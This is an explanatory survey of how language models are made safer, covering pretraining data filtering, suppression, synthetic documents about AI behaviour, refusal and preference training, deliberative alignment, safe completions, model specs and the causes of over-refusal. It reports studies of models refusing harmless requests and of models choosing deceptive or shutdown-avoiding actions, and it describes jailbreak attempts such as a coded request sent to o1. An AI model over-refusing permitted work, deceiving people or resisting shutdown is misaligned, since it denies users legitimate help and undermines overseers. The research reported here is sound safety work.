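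The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) explains that OpenAI filtered pretraining data with its moderation tool and safety classifiers, but considered this an extra layer of protection because filtering can't deal with harms that depend on context. For example, the same chemistry paper could help a student or a poisoner. Other developers also filter for safety, but to very different extents. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions "considerable safety filtering". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter for personal data and sexually explicit or similar content, and leaves detection of individual harms to future versions.

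O'Brien and colleagues reviewed such statements in 2025 and found no frontier developer that had published precise details of what it removed, how much it removed, and how it judged the result. Without a matching unfiltered model, an outsider can't tell how much of gpt-oss's behaviour on biology comes from the filter and how much from refusal training.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one paragraph is a problem. In their experiment on medical text, Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. In terms of the pretraining formula, they minimised

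Σ *m*ₜ · (−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

where *m*ₜ is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others. The model then gets no reward for predicting the medical tokens. In one version it could still see them as context for the words that followed, while in the other, stronger version a placeholder took their place.

Deciding which tokens are medical is the difficult part, since "virus" may mean a computer virus. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can describe in words. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated several medical features, then used those labels to train a classifier that needs little compute. When they flipped a small share of the labels at random, the filter became much less effective.

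In the largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, filtering out tokens cut effective computing power to a 7,000th, while filtering out whole documents cut it only to about a 30th. For the same loss of performance in medicine, token filtering also harmed performance in biology less. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams.

When asked everyday health questions, the filtered models did not abstain but wrote answers such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". A judge model rated their answers correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. Removing a subject from pretraining can therefore replace accurate answers with hallucinations, and a developer that wants the model to decline still has to train it to do so.

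Rathi and Radford also trained the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. On new health questions, the model trained with medical tokens removed refused twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The other models had the same refusal training, so this over-refusal came from combining that training with document filtering.

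The researchers think the token-filtered model learned to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easy when a whole subject is missing from its training data. But filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so it would be hard to teach them to answer questions about one and refuse questions about the other. A developer who wants a model to answer some questions within a subject and refuse others, such as helping with vaccine production but not weapons, may need a model that understands both.

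This may explain why experiments on toxic text have found the opposite. Longpre and colleagues found that models that had seen less toxicity were worse at recognising it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works against precise knowledge found in only a few documents, but not against tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which need no special facts. They tested this by attacking two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from another team, one trained on text filtered to remove harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning and considerably more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. Both models are small, so the distinction is still a hypothesis.

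### Training against a subject

Filters always miss something. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use some of the removed text to train the model in reverse. They filter out the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of the tokens, and pretrain on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they take one step that makes the most strongly medical text *less* probable. Leaving aside the details of the optimiser, the two kinds of step are

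θ ← θ − η∇L(remaining text), and θ ← θ + *c*η∇L(medical text)

where θ stands for the weights, L is the average prediction error, η is the step size and *c* sets the strength of the suppression.

They trained models with up to about 1 billion parameters, then counted how many tokens of medical papers each one needed to train on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. They also measured the rise in loss on exam questions. A higher loss means the model gives the right answer a lower probability. The table shows the results for the largest models. Unlearning here means RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal representation of a subject after pretraining.

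| Method | Medicine: rise in loss | Biology: rise in loss | Other subjects: rise in loss | Retraining needed (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2.09 million |

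Suppression made the attacker use 20 times as much text as filtering alone did, and its advantage grew with model size. All these amounts are much smaller than the 300 million tokens in "Deep Ignorance", but the two papers measure recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi measure how much text the model needs before it predicts medical papers well, which it may do partly by learning the style of journal articles. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. In a longer attack, the suppressed model stayed worse at medical questions than the document-filtered one but ended about level with the token-filtered one. Suppression seems to delay recovery, and how long depends on what the attacker wants the model to do.

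### The cost to neighbouring science

Every method in that table made the model worse at biology, which was not a target for removal. The loss in biology was about a third of the loss in medicine with either kind of filtering, and about a seventh with suppression. Other subjects barely declined, so an average over many school and university subjects would hide most of the damage. Chen and colleagues also found that an aggressive filter for weapons content mainly hurts performance in chemistry and biology. The decline in those subjects was not significant at the threshold they chose, but the filter was not very strong at that threshold.

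Random samples of the mid-training text removed in "Deep Ignorance" show how such losses arise. They include a review of possible causes of Crohn's disease and an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics. They also include texts unrelated to biology, such as an article about a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short, a news story on oil prices during the pandemic, and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer. The weak filter, which used the classifier as a second check, removed all of these. O'Brien and colleagues say their filters probably have many false positives and that they chose to remove too much rather than too little.

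If a model refuses a harmless question, the user can rephrase it, and the developer can retune the model. Missing knowledge is harder to fix. The developer can put the missing text in the prompt or train the model further on the subject. Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and a fuller version to trusted users. They found that adding the knowledge back would cost a developer much less than training from scratch.

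*An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, by researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a way to get models with and without dangerous knowledge from a single training run. The method adds a group of extra neurons for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, for instance, only the virology neurons can change, so deleting them later removes most of what it learned from that text. With four subjects, one run gives 16 possible models, because each group can be kept or deleted. In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, deletion removed knowledge about as well as filtering the training data did, and was about as hard to reverse. These tests measured text prediction, not answers to questions, and Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model. The method would not help where dangerous and ordinary knowledge are too closely entangled to separate.

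### Adding false facts, refusals and moral lessons

Developers can also add text. O'Brien and colleagues first tried adding errors. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two versions of the threat-related papers, one with plausible mistakes that a non-expert would miss and one that was close to nonsense, full of misplaced school-level cell biology. They mixed these documents into mid-training for models already pretrained on filtered data, hoping that models with false beliefs would be harder to teach the correct information than models that simply lacked it.

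O'Brien and colleagues found no convincing improvement over filtering alone when they added the false documents, although the models learned slightly more slowly during fine-tuning on one version of the test. In many cases the false documents raised scores on the proxy. The researchers offer two possible reasons. The documents may have made the models familiar enough with biological vocabulary to guess better. Also, because Claude rewrote each paper separately, the errors did not form a consistent false account for the models to learn.

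Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, had more success with text that treats harmful subjects responsibly. They scored web documents for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 5, using classifiers based on ratings by a larger model. They then made several changes to the pretraining data of a 1.7-billion-parameter model:

- **Rewriting.** A language model rephrased harmful passages with explanations and warnings, producing about 100 billion tokens.
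- **Refusals.** The most harmful pages became conversations in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant declines, gives a reason and sometimes suggests an alternative.
- **Moral lessons.** A model turned those conversations into articles, so that the same principles also appear outside dialogue.
- **Warning markers.** The team inserted a special marker into harmful passages. When the finished model writes, a search procedure can avoid continuations that make the marker likely.

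Filtering, new text and a different way of generating answers together reduced the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss on standard benchmarks, but Maini and colleagues report a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal. Because the reduction comes from all three changes, it can't be credited to the refusals alone. The other team's models that O'Brien and colleagues attacked came from this project, and filtering alone gave those models little protection.

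Rewriting can lose facts as well. One of the paper's examples starts from a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewritten version is a conversation between a parent and a child about a postcard "from a long time ago", and its opening omits the town and the year. Maini and colleagues wanted to keep the information and add context. A model trained on this version would learn that lynching was wrong, but it would learn less about what happened in Duluth.

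### Describing how an AI should behave

Pretraining text also contains a great deal about AI, from science fiction to research papers on how AI could deceive people. A base model continues documents, so if most documents about AI assistants show them scheming, its likely continuation of "You are an AI assistant" might describe a scheming one. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in the text about AI they were trained on.

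The team trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. They trained the remaining two on ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs face high-stakes decisions. In one set of documents the AIs behave as their developers intend, and in the other they deceive people, seek power or avoid being shut down. The documents included news reports, textbook chapters and film plots.

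The team then gave the models short scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often they chose the misaligned one, which goes against the developers' intentions. The synthetic documents covered situations from the first group of questions, which came from articles. The team wrote no documents for the second group, which came from textbooks.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
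|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The result on the textbook questions matters most, because the model could have learned the expected answers to the article questions from the roughly 2,800 synthetic documents for each one. However, both sets of questions use the same two-option format and cover similar risks, so the improvement may be smaller in situations that look different from these questions.

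Part of the effect remained after all four models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a system prompt for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model pretrained on examples of good conduct chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model pretrained on text about misbehaving AIs also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues compare this with the finding that some toxic text in pretraining makes toxicity easier to remove later.

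Adding examples of good conduct lowered scores on seven capability tests by two to four percentage points on average, and by more on some of them. With the examples present throughout pretraining, accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%. Adding them only in mid-training, or in a short extra stage afterwards, left that score at 83% but lowered MMLU from 53% to 47%. The team had the resources for only one run of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance. In another test, the good examples did not stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data.

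These results don't show how often a model refuses harmful or harmless requests. The scenarios are about deception and self-preservation, while the safety examples in post-training were mostly about misuse. Tice and colleagues think this mismatch may be why the best model became slightly worse on their test during post-training.

Researchers disagree about when to add such documents. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on documents about compassion after its main pretraining, and notes that, compared with mixing the documents in from the start, adding them late could strengthen their effect, because the model learns them last, or weaken it. Tice and colleagues found that late documents had the larger effect before post-training. After post-training, the model trained on the documents throughout made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, compared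 with 15.2% for the model trained on them only in the short final stage. The late version used about a tenth as much synthetic text, so it would be the obvious choice for most developers.

Later results are mixed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews several studies from the same year. In one, documents about a developer's written principles improved a model's behaviour in new agent tasks, and the improvement persisted after reinforcement learning. In another, the effects tended to disappear when the model was trained to reason, and there was no clear benefit in realistic conversations or agent tasks. In a third, the effects were weaker when a user pressed the model to act against the principles. Models can also misread documents that contain negations, which complicates the method because it often has to describe what an AI should *not* do.

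Tice and colleagues used neither reinforcement learning nor reasoning training, both now standard for leading models. The effects of pretraining behind their 9% result therefore had to persist through less further training than they would in a commercial model.

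## How models are taught to refuse

Developers combine several methods of teaching refusals in post-training, and a single borderline request shows how they differ. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, discusses a user who asks what battery, wiring and current will reliably set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance, and how often it will misfire. Researchers call this kind of request dual-use, because someone preparing a fireworks display might need these figures and so might someone building a bomb.

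### Refusals as examples to imitate

In a supervised example, the prompt would be the fireworks question, and the response to imitate might be "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Training uses the same formula as pretraining, but normally counts only the tokens of the response:

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where *x* is the prompt and *y* the response. Training therefore makes the refusal more probable after this prompt and, to some extent, after similar ones.

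The example gives no reason for the refusal. The model has to learn from many other examples whether the explosive, the distance or the word "reliably" matters. If the data held only harmful prompts and refusals, a model could fit the data perfectly by refusing anything that sounded dangerous. Developers therefore add harmless prompts that look harmful and pair them with proper answers.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a public dataset containing both harmful and harmless prompts. Some are plain requests and others are adversarial, meaning they use jailbreak tricks. A model trained only on the plain prompts was the best at refusing plain harmful requests but improved only slightly against adversarial ones. Training on as few as 2,000 examples from the full mix made a model significantly safer.

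Olmo 3 shows how such data fit into a complete recipe. For the 32-billion-parameter "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, Ettinger and colleagues used 2.25 million supervised examples. About 86,000 of them, or 3.8%, were safety examples:

- **WildJailbreak** supplied about 40,000 prompts.
- **WildGuardMix** supplied about 37,000. According to *WildGuard* (2024), its developers built it to train a safeguard classifier, using model-written prompts, real conversations and material from human annotators.
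- **CoCoNot**, a dataset about when a model should not comply, supplied about 9,500.

The Olmo team took only the prompts from these sources. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, generated the reasoning and the responses. So although people wrote some of the prompts, an outside company's model determined which ones were refused and how.

Refusals seem to depend on specific training examples more than other behaviours do. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested filtering on a 1% sample of the supervised data for the smaller Olmo 3 Think model. Many of the model's broad behaviours came back even when the researchers trained it on a narrow slice of the data, such as code alone. They suspect that almost any assistant-style example puts the model into a general assistant mode. Refusal was the main exception and was much easier to filter out. The experiment was small,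 but it suggests that developers who want refusals at this stage have to include examples of them.

### Preference learning

In preference learning, the training data compare responses. A rater might see two replies to the fireworks question, one a bare refusal and the other an overview of safety rules, and choose the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a score *r*. In the standard version, the scores predict the raters' choices:

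P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If seven raters in ten prefer the refusal, a reward model that fits them well will score it about 0.85 higher than the overview.

The developer then trains the language model to maximise

E[*r*(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage. The first term is the average reward for the model's responses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over those responses. It is zero if the model has not changed and grows as π becomes more different from π₀. β sets how strongly that difference is penalized.

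For a fixed reward model, the best possible solution is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^(*r*(x, y)/β)

To see what β does, suppose the starting model has only two replies to the fireworks question, the refusal and the overview, and gives each half the time. With seven raters in ten preferring the refusal, the formula gives these results:

| β | How often the trained model refuses |
|---|---|
| 4 | 55% |
| 1 | 70% |
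| 0.25 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

With a high β, the model hardly changes. At β = 1, in this example, it refuses as often as the raters chose the refusal. At lower values, a 70% majority makes refusal nearly certain, and the three raters who preferred the overview have almost no influence. Real training only approximates this solution, but a low β still tends to turn a moderate preference among raters into a response the model gives almost every time. It also makes it easier for the model to exploit mistakes in the reward model, for instance by repeating a phrase that happens to score well.

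Raters' preferences affect training through *r*. A rater who knows about fireworks may see a routine question, while another may think of a bomb. A third may choose the refusal because the overview was long or preachy. The reward model combines these reasons into one number, so training can't distinguish a judgement about danger from a dislike of the tone. Developers usually give raters guidelines, which make the choices more consistent but also introduce the preferences of whoever wrote them. Raters' preferences can also affect accuracy, as a later section explains.

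DPO, which both Apertus and Olmo 3 use, comes from the same objective and keeps β, but trains on the pairs directly without a separate reward model. The pairs need not come from raters. For Olmo 3 Think, Qwen3 32B wrote every preferred response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. The team relied on the larger model being better overall, so no person or judge model had to compare the responses. About 11,900 of the 200,000 pairs, or 6%, used safety prompts. On those, training steered Olmo toward Qwen3 32B's response, whether that was a refusal or an answer.

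In the final reinforcement learning stage, Ettinger and colleagues dropped the divergence penalty, in effect setting β to zero. Their algorithm still limits how far a token's probability can usefully move in a single update, but many small updates can add up to a large change. They found that removing the penalty did not make training unstable or lead the model to over-optimise its rewards. But training on instruction-following tasks alone made the model better at obeying precise constraints and worse at ordinary chat. Mixing in other tasks prevented this.

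The roughly 105,000 prompts for this stage covered mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety category. Ettinger and colleagues tested safety after each stage, both for the Think models and for the "Instruct" models, which answer without a long written chain of reasoning:

| Overall safety score | After supervised training | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
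|---|---|---|---|
| Think, 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Think, 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |
| Instruct, 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Instruct, 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

The Think models improved slightly at each stage. When the team extended the larger model's reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps, its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. The larger Apertus model also began refusing more during reinforcement learning on tasks unrelated to safety. Some of Olmo's chat prompts came from real conversations and may have included unsafe requests, and a judge model could have rewarded Olmo for refusing them. Better instruction following might also have helped raise the score. The published scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

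### Written rules in place of individual labels

Human comparisons are slow to collect, and a change of policy can make old comparisons wrong. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, replaced many human comparisons with a list of written principles. In the first stage, a model answers a harmful prompt, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of responses according to a principle, and the developer trains the reward model on its choices. For the fireworks question, the principle might be to choose the response less likely to help someone cause injury. People still wrote the principles, and in the original experiments they also supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

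OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, divide a policy into small statements that a grader model can check. For the fireworks question, these might be "the response gives exact specifications", "the response explains why it declines" and "the response lectures the user". The total reward is

*r* = *r*_helpful + Σ *w*ᵢ*φ*ᵢ

where *φ*ᵢ is the grader's estimate that statement *i* is true and *w*ᵢ is a positive or negative weight. To discourage lecturing, the developer gives that statement a negative weight and no longer has to hope that raters will mark lectures down. If the policy changes, the developer can edit the statements without collecting new comparisons.

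Both methods use written rules to produce a training signal, but the model in training sees only the resulting examples or scores. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that this forces the model to reverse-engineer the policy, which takes a lot of data and leads to mistakes on borderline cases. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the policy itself, in four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
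2. It gives this model safety-related prompts together with the relevant part of the policy. The model reasons about the policy and answers, and a second model that can see the policy filters out poor responses.
3. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and answers. Because the policy is no longer in front of it, the model has to learn what the policy contains.
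4. In reinforcement learning, a reward model with access to the policy scores new answers.

A training example for the fireworks question would therefore contain the question, some reasoning about the rules on explosives, and an answer. People write the policies but don't have to label the reasoning or the answers.

OpenAI illustrates the result with a coded message it sent to o1, its first reasoning model. The message contained a request for ways to take untraceable payments for a pornographic website so that the police couldn't find the owner, and an instruction not to print the decoded text. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the message, identified it as an attempt to get around the rules, recalled the policy on helping with wrongdoing, and refused. OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time at refusing jailbreaks while still answering harmless questions.

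Researchers have since published similar methods for open models. In *SaRO* (2025), GPT-4o writes training examples that restate the request, check it against safety policies and then reconsider the answer. Imitating such examples may make a model worse at other reasoning. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), a model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, fell from 49.2 to 47.5 after supervised safety training. With reinforcement learning instead, the score was 49.7. Ettinger and colleagues found that GPQA scores typically vary by about 1.5 points between runs of the same model, so the drop isn't strong evidence that supervised safety training harms reasoning.

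OpenAI also used deliberative alignment for o3, the model that Yuan and colleagues tested on the fireworks question. In the published excerpt of its reasoning, o3 treated the question as a technical calculation and did not mention any policy. It then recommended specific components. When the user asked more bluntly for the same information, beginning "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", o3 recalled the rule against instructions for weapons and refused in one sentence. Training on the policy did not prevent the first answer, because nothing in the question's wording led the model to apply it.

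### Safe completions

Yuan and colleagues think the problem is that refusal training makes the model judge the user's intent, which it usually can't know. Safe completions, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, make the model focus on what its answer would enable someone to do. The supervised examples still contain reasoning about the policy, but now show three kinds of response: a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, or a refusal with a reason and some alternatives. In one example, a user asks whether they could pay for gum and walk out with earbuds hidden in a bag. The response is a refusal that explains this is theft and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

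The larger change is to the reward in reinforcement learning:

*r* = *h* × *s*

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Safety, *s*, is 1 for a response that follows the policy, 0 for a serious violation, and something in between for a minor one. Helpfulness, *h*, can come from doing the task or from offering useful alternatives and a clear explanation. Some invented scores for the fireworks question show how this works:

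| Response | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete specification | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General answer with a few exact figures | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| No figures, but relevant standards and a checklist | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Because the formula multiplies the two scores, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a serious violation. But a slightly unsafe answer can still score higher than a bare refusal if the safety grader penalizes small violations only lightly.

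GPT-5's actual response resembled the last row. The model declined to give the figures, referred the user to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and recommended working under a licensed pyrotechnician. It also offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers and a circuit template without numbers.

OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing at the same time. Models previously had to refuse anything that too closely resembled "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. The test is now whether the response would make harm materially easier. For example, a model may describe car thieves' common methods in general terms but not give a usable procedure. If the user states a harmful aim, such as blowing up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information.

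To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, meant to differ only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, although those two models differ in many other ways. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, two-thirds of them about illicit activity, and had a reasoning model grade four responses to each.

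In the controlled pair, safe completions made responses to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit activity, but Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were minor, which would fit a reward that tolerates small violations. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

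In the controlled pair, helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4 rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. The gain on malicious prompts is easy to achieve because a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2, so a model can gain a point without helping with the request. The researchers also measured helpfulness only among safe responses, which leaves out the loss to a professional who would have got the firing specifications from o3 but gets less from GPT-5.

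Human reviewers also judged responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit activity, chosen at random from the same pool of ChatGPT prompts. Their helpfulness ratings included unsafe responses. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of responses without knowing which model wrote which. OpenAI did not show them its policy, so they judged safety for themselves.

| | Refusal training | Safe completions |
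|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: responses judged safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: responses judged safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. In the controlled pair, the share of responses that reviewers rated clearly unsafe was also a third lower with safe completions. These results are the better evidence that the method works, because they don't depend on OpenAI's grader or its policy.

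On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe, but the one trained on safe completions scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. Graders rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The results were less consistent for the faster version of GPT-5, which does not reason before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this version handled illicit requests better than GPT-4o, a gain OpenAI attributes to safe completions, but did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's researchers judged the sexual-exploitation failures to be low in severity.

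Other researchers have moved beyond bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) leaves the decision to refuse in place but adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes, so that the model explains the refusal and suggests alternatives. OpenAI now uses the safe completion rate as the main measure in its safety benchmarks for GPT-6 Astra. It also applies the idea of safe completion to agents, whose actions must be safe as well as their final message. A separate part of Astra's post-training teaches stricter limits for users who are, or seem to be, under 18.

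### Who writes the policy

When training uses written rules, someone has to write them. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) says it defines how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose changes and that a group from across the company approves them. Dozens of people have written parts of the text, and staff in research, safety, policy, legal and communications comment on it. OpenAI also takes public feedback but makes the final decision itself.

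The Spec distinguishes hard rules from defaults. Users and operators can't override the hard rules, which cover such things as catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and breaking the law. A request for help with a bomb falls under the hard rules. Defaults apply until someone asks for something else. Truthfulness is a default, although OpenAI says only an explicit instruction can override it. A user can, for example, ask for an essay written from a false premise.

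The rules can also depend on who supplies the information. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, the February 2025 version of the spec classed hazardous information as "restricted", meaning that the model should not provide it but could transform text that the user supplied. Under that rule, a model that declined to specify a firing circuit could presumably still translate a data sheet that the user pasted in.

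The Spec includes short examples, most with one response that complies and one that violates it. When a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the compliant response starts on the plan, while the violating one raises ethical questions first. These paired examples have the same format as preference pairs, but OpenAI says the Spec is mainly for people to read. The Spec omits some internal policy details and the training methods. In a brief account of how it taught the Spec to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it trained the model on "a large and varied set of examples" of the principles in realistic situations, with further training on topics such as mental health and common sense in agent tasks. OpenAI does not say how many examples there were or who wrote them.

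OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that the company's models don't yet follow it fully, because OpenAI usually writes it to describe behaviour up to three months ahead and because training can miss unusual cases or teach the wrong lesson. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 short test conversations to measure compliance with all the parts of the Spec that concern text. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, o3 in 80%, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the models and gave itself the highest score, though it used marking notes that people had checked. The conversations are everyday ones with no deliberate tricks, so the results don't measure how well the models resist jailbreaks.

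Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the constitution is part of Claude's training and contains principles that Claude learns to apply through its own reasoning. This is meant to work better than memorising a list of banned topics. The approach sounds closer to deliberative alignment than to the original Constitutional AI, but the description is too short to show how similar the training is. Anthropic also says that human trainers review Claude's responses "over thousands of iterations", but it doesn't explain who the trainers are or what happens when they disagree with each other or with the constitution.

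## Why safety-tuned models refuse harmless requests

A developer can write a sensible policy, label the training examples correctly and still end up with a model that refuses harmless requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary instructions mixed with refusals. The resulting model refused to explain how to blow up a house, but it also refused to explain how to blow up a balloon and recommended following safety guidelines when handling balloons.

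### How refusals spread

Suppose a training example pairs a harmful prompt *x* with a refusal *r*. Training moves the weights θ slightly in the direction that makes the refusal more probable:

θ ← θ + η∇log p(r | x)

The model uses the same weights for every other prompt, so this step also affects a harmless prompt *x′*. The log-probability of refusing it changes by approximately

η ∇log p(r | x′) · ∇log p(r | x)

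Each gradient (∇) lists how strongly every weight affects the probability of refusing one of the two prompts. If the two lists are similar, their product is large and positive, and the model becomes more likely to refuse the harmless prompt too. If the model handles the two prompts in unrelated ways, the product is close to zero, and the probability of refusing the harmless prompt barely changes.

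In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimated a similar quantity for small sets of harmful prompts, harmless lookalikes and ordinary prompts. They looked only at the first token of the response, because it largely determines whether the rest is a refusal. The similarity between harmful prompts and lookalikes stayed high throughout safety tuning. The tuning taught the models to refuse without teaching them to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

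The researchers also tracked how Qwen2.5 1.5B responded to three prompts during tuning. The prompts were about "terminating" people the user disliked, eliminating jobs at a company, and how a hurricane forms. Even for the hurricane question, the probability of a refusal reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of training. The model still usually answers at that point, so a test that records only its most likely response would miss the change.

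Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) investigated which parts of a harmful prompt lead models to refuse harmless requests as well in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and keep everything else. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a request for help opening one legally. The researchers call the parts that remain refusal triggers.

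One test of these triggers used a version of Llama 3 that a third party had altered so that it rarely refused. The model refused 3.6% of harmless requests containing the triggers before safety tuning, and 71.4% after tuning on a mix of refusals and ordinary answers. The rate fell to 45.4% with looser paraphrases, which dropped details such as the filing cabinet. Words like "office" and "filing cabinet" are harmless, but in the refusal examples they always came before a refusal, so using them as a cue helps the model fit its training data.

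Repetitive refusals in the safety data probably make this worse. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that only 4.8% of two-word sequences were distinct in the responses of WildJailbreak, the dataset that supplied many of Olmo 3's safety prompts, compared with 20.5% in general instruction data. Thousands of different prompts therefore train the model towards the same few phrases.

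*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that gradients from harmful examples resembled one another and lay mostly in a few directions, so their effects accumulated. Gradients from harmless examples were much more scattered. On harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the accumulated effect favoured a refusal over the correct helpful answer. This may be why some over-refusal persists even when the training data include helpful answers to such prompts.

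Refusal also seems to depend partly on a fairly simple pattern of activity inside the model that is similar across many subjects. If a harmless prompt triggers this pattern, the model may refuse even though it has detected the difference in meaning between that prompt and a harmful one. In Llama 2 7B, Chen and colleagues saw harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes form separate groups at layer 13 of 32, but the groups overlapped increasingly in later layers. They judged this from plots that compress thousands of dimensions into very few, so some of the difference may remain in later layers without appearing in the plots.

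Pretraining may affect how easily refusals spread to harmless requests. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained tiny two-layer models to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, then trained them to refuse one of the two tasks. Models trained equally on both tasks from the start used the same component for both, and early in refusal training they wrongly refused the other task as well. Models trained mostly on one task at first developed partly separate components, and their refusals hardly spread. This is good evidence that shared components can cause over-refusal, but copying symbols is very different from judging whether a question about explosives is harmful.

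### The amount and mix of safety data

Bianchi and colleagues showed in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) that a small number of refusals in the fine-tuning data can make a model much safer. According to Lu and colleagues' summary, a fine-tuning set with about 5% refusals was often enough to produce safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts. Bianchi and colleagues also noticed that the tuned models sometimes refused harmless requests.

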